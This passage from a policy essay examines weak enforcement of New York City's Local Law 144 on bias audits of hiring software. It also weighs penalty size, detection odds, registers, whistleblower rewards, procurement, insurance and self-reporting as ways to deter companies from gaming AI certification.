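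Employers had a rational motive for hiding bad results. A rejected applicant could use a posted ratio of 0.73 as evidence in court, and a discrimination case can cost an employer far more than the fine it risks by keeping the ratio secret. That fine is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

### What the Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the law's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement "ineffective". The city department had relied mainly on complaints and received two, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms From Hustling* (2026). Few people can complain about software they do not know exists, and those who tried would probably have failed, since DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's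 test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how employers published the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

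The department took the names of those 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits, so even a perfect review would have missed the worst offenders, which had published none.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of posted audits, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The accepted changes should improve the checking of companies that publish audits, but the refusals leave companies that hide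 their audits almost as safe from enforcement as before.

### Changes since the audit

The department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale, a law firm, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Law firms profit when clients fear enforcement, but the extra staff weaken the department's main excuse for waiting for complaints.

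A City Council bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office within the department. The office would have an online complaint portal and could recommend enforcement but not impose fines. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Neither measure stops employers from deciding for themselves whether Local Law 144 covers them.

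Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants about automated tools, but not to commission bias audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). The Illinois rule gives employers a more direct reason than Local Law 144 does to make their tools fairer, but someone still has to discover the discrimination.

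### How large a penalty has to be

The reasoning about lenient certifiers also applies to the companies they certify. If gaming saves G dollars and the chance of detection is q, a penalty P deters a company that cares only about money if

P > G ÷ q.

If gaming saves $2 million and the chance of detection is 5%, close to the 6% in the New York review, the penalty must exceed $40 million to deter it. If the chance is 37%, the most favourable figure for an audit with hidden questions and five canaries, a penalty above about $5.4 million is enough.

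Improving detection is better than raising the penalty because investigators make mistakes. The last column of this table assumes that an honest company has a 1% chance of being wrongly punished.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed | Expected cost to an honest company |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 million | $400,000 |
| 20% | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 37% | $5.4 million | $54,000 |

The AI Act's penalties would deter this company only if detection were likely or the company were large. A provider that gives a notified body misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Treating euros and dollars as equal, a €7.5 million fine is enough to deter the company if the chance of detection is 37%. If the chance is 5%, the fine is enough only if turnover exceeds €4 billion. The limit for small companies is the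 lower of the two figures. A startup with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €200,000, so this fine alone would not deter it from a €2 million fraud even if detection were certain.

The formula leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which can make the real penalty much larger. A hospital that learns of a false pass may drop every product the company sells. But reputation protects buyers only when they hear about the fraud and have another supplier.

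It also assumes that companies, like certifiers, can pay the fine. Deterring a startup with only $10 million in assets requires a chance of detection above 20%, however large the fine. Startups are also the most likely to take the risk, since one that will fail without a certificate has little to lose. Penalties for individuals can help, because the manager who orders the gaming may earn a bonus now and work elsewhere by the time the company pays. WilmerHale reports that New York's department has already shown it is willing to pursue individuals in its other work.

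### Exposing and punishing a false pass

University researchers first brought Volkswagen's fraud to light, internal documents revealed Meta's clean-up of its ad library, and the accusations against Delve surfaced through a former customer. Routine inspection exposed none of them. To raise q, a scheme should therefore make it easier for outsiders and employees to contribute evidence.

A public register is the cheapest first step. New York has no central collection of audits, and Wright and colleagues' students opened an average of 19 pages per employer looking for an audit. A register should list every certificate with its scope, version, expiry date and current status, and keep withdrawn certificates visible. It could also reduce null compliance if employers had to file a short statement when they believed they were exempt. A statement such as "We use this tool, but it never outweighs the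 interview" would give inspectors a claim to check, which they don't have when an employer files nothing, and a company can be punished for lying in it.

Incident reports reveal failures that tests missed. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers will generally have to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days. These reports would be more useful for certification if the certifier also received them and had to review the certificate in response. They tend to miss slow or hidden harm. For example, an applicant rejected by biased software usually sees only an ordinary rejection.

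Whistleblowers can expose deliberate concealment. In New York, the people who knew about unposted audits were the auditors and the employers' own staff. The City Council planned to consider a pilot programme that would reward AI whistleblowers, according to WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI*. The American securities regulator already pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. On a $5.4 million penalty, that would be $540,000 to $1.6 million, enough to compensate many employees for a damaged career. Rewards also attract weak or malicious accusations, so the regulator should pay only after confirming the evidence. Whistleblowers also need protection from dismissal, and confidentiality agreements should not stop auditors from reporting fraud to the authorities.

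Buyers can punish a company without a trial. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audit requirements in their purchasing, especially for health and defence, where the requirements should be strongest. A hospital could hold back part of each payment until its chatbot passes the next retest, which works even against a startup too poor to pay a fine. The threat is weaker when the buyer depends on the supplier. A hospital that has built its appointment system around one chatbot will be tempted to overlook a lapsed certificate.

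Insurance makes a company pay now for the risk of a future failure. If an insurer thinks a false pass would add $500,000 a year to its expected claims, it has a reason to investigate and can then raise the premium or refuse cover, unless its policy excludes harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to quickly settle insurers' pending requests for such exclusions, and to require explicit AI cover from frontier developers that sell to the state. The insurer should pay injured patients first and then recover the money from a company that lied to it, because rejecting the claim would leave the patients to bear the losses from the company's fraud.

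### Do harsh penalties discourage honesty?

Companies and some researchers object that harsh penalties discourage firms from looking for problems. A company that never commissions an audit has no damaging report to hide or have used against it in court. New York's experience supports the objection, since the employers that paid for audits and withheld them were probably responding to legal risk. Wright and colleagues add that no federal body had promised to protect employers that published an audit to comply with a local law.

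One response is to punish concealment more severely than the fault itself. A company that discovers it should not have passed will report this only if the penalty for reporting is lower than the expected penalty for silence. If the full penalty is $40 million and the chance of detection is 5%, silence costs $2 million on average, so the discount for self-reporting would have to exceed 95%. If the penalty is $5.4 million and the chance is 37%, a discount of just over 63% is enough. Better detection therefore reduces the discount needed. The discount should apply only to prompt reports, because otherwise a company could cheat for a year, keep the savings and then confess for a reduced penalty.

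Brundage and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, a safe harbour that legally protects good-faith auditing and safety research when the auditors follow established best practice. Connecticut takes a milder approach and lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination claims. This rewards testing, but an employer may show the court only its most flattering results.

Compulsory audits also answer part of the objection, because a company that must be audited cannot choose to stay ignorant. Local Law 144 made audits compulsory, but employers could avoid them by deciding that the law did not cover them. Protection also has to have a time limit. An employer that learns its software rejects qualified women deserves time to repair or replace it, perhaps 60 days. If it is still using the same software a year later, the audit should count against the employer, which knew about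 the discrimination and chose to continue.
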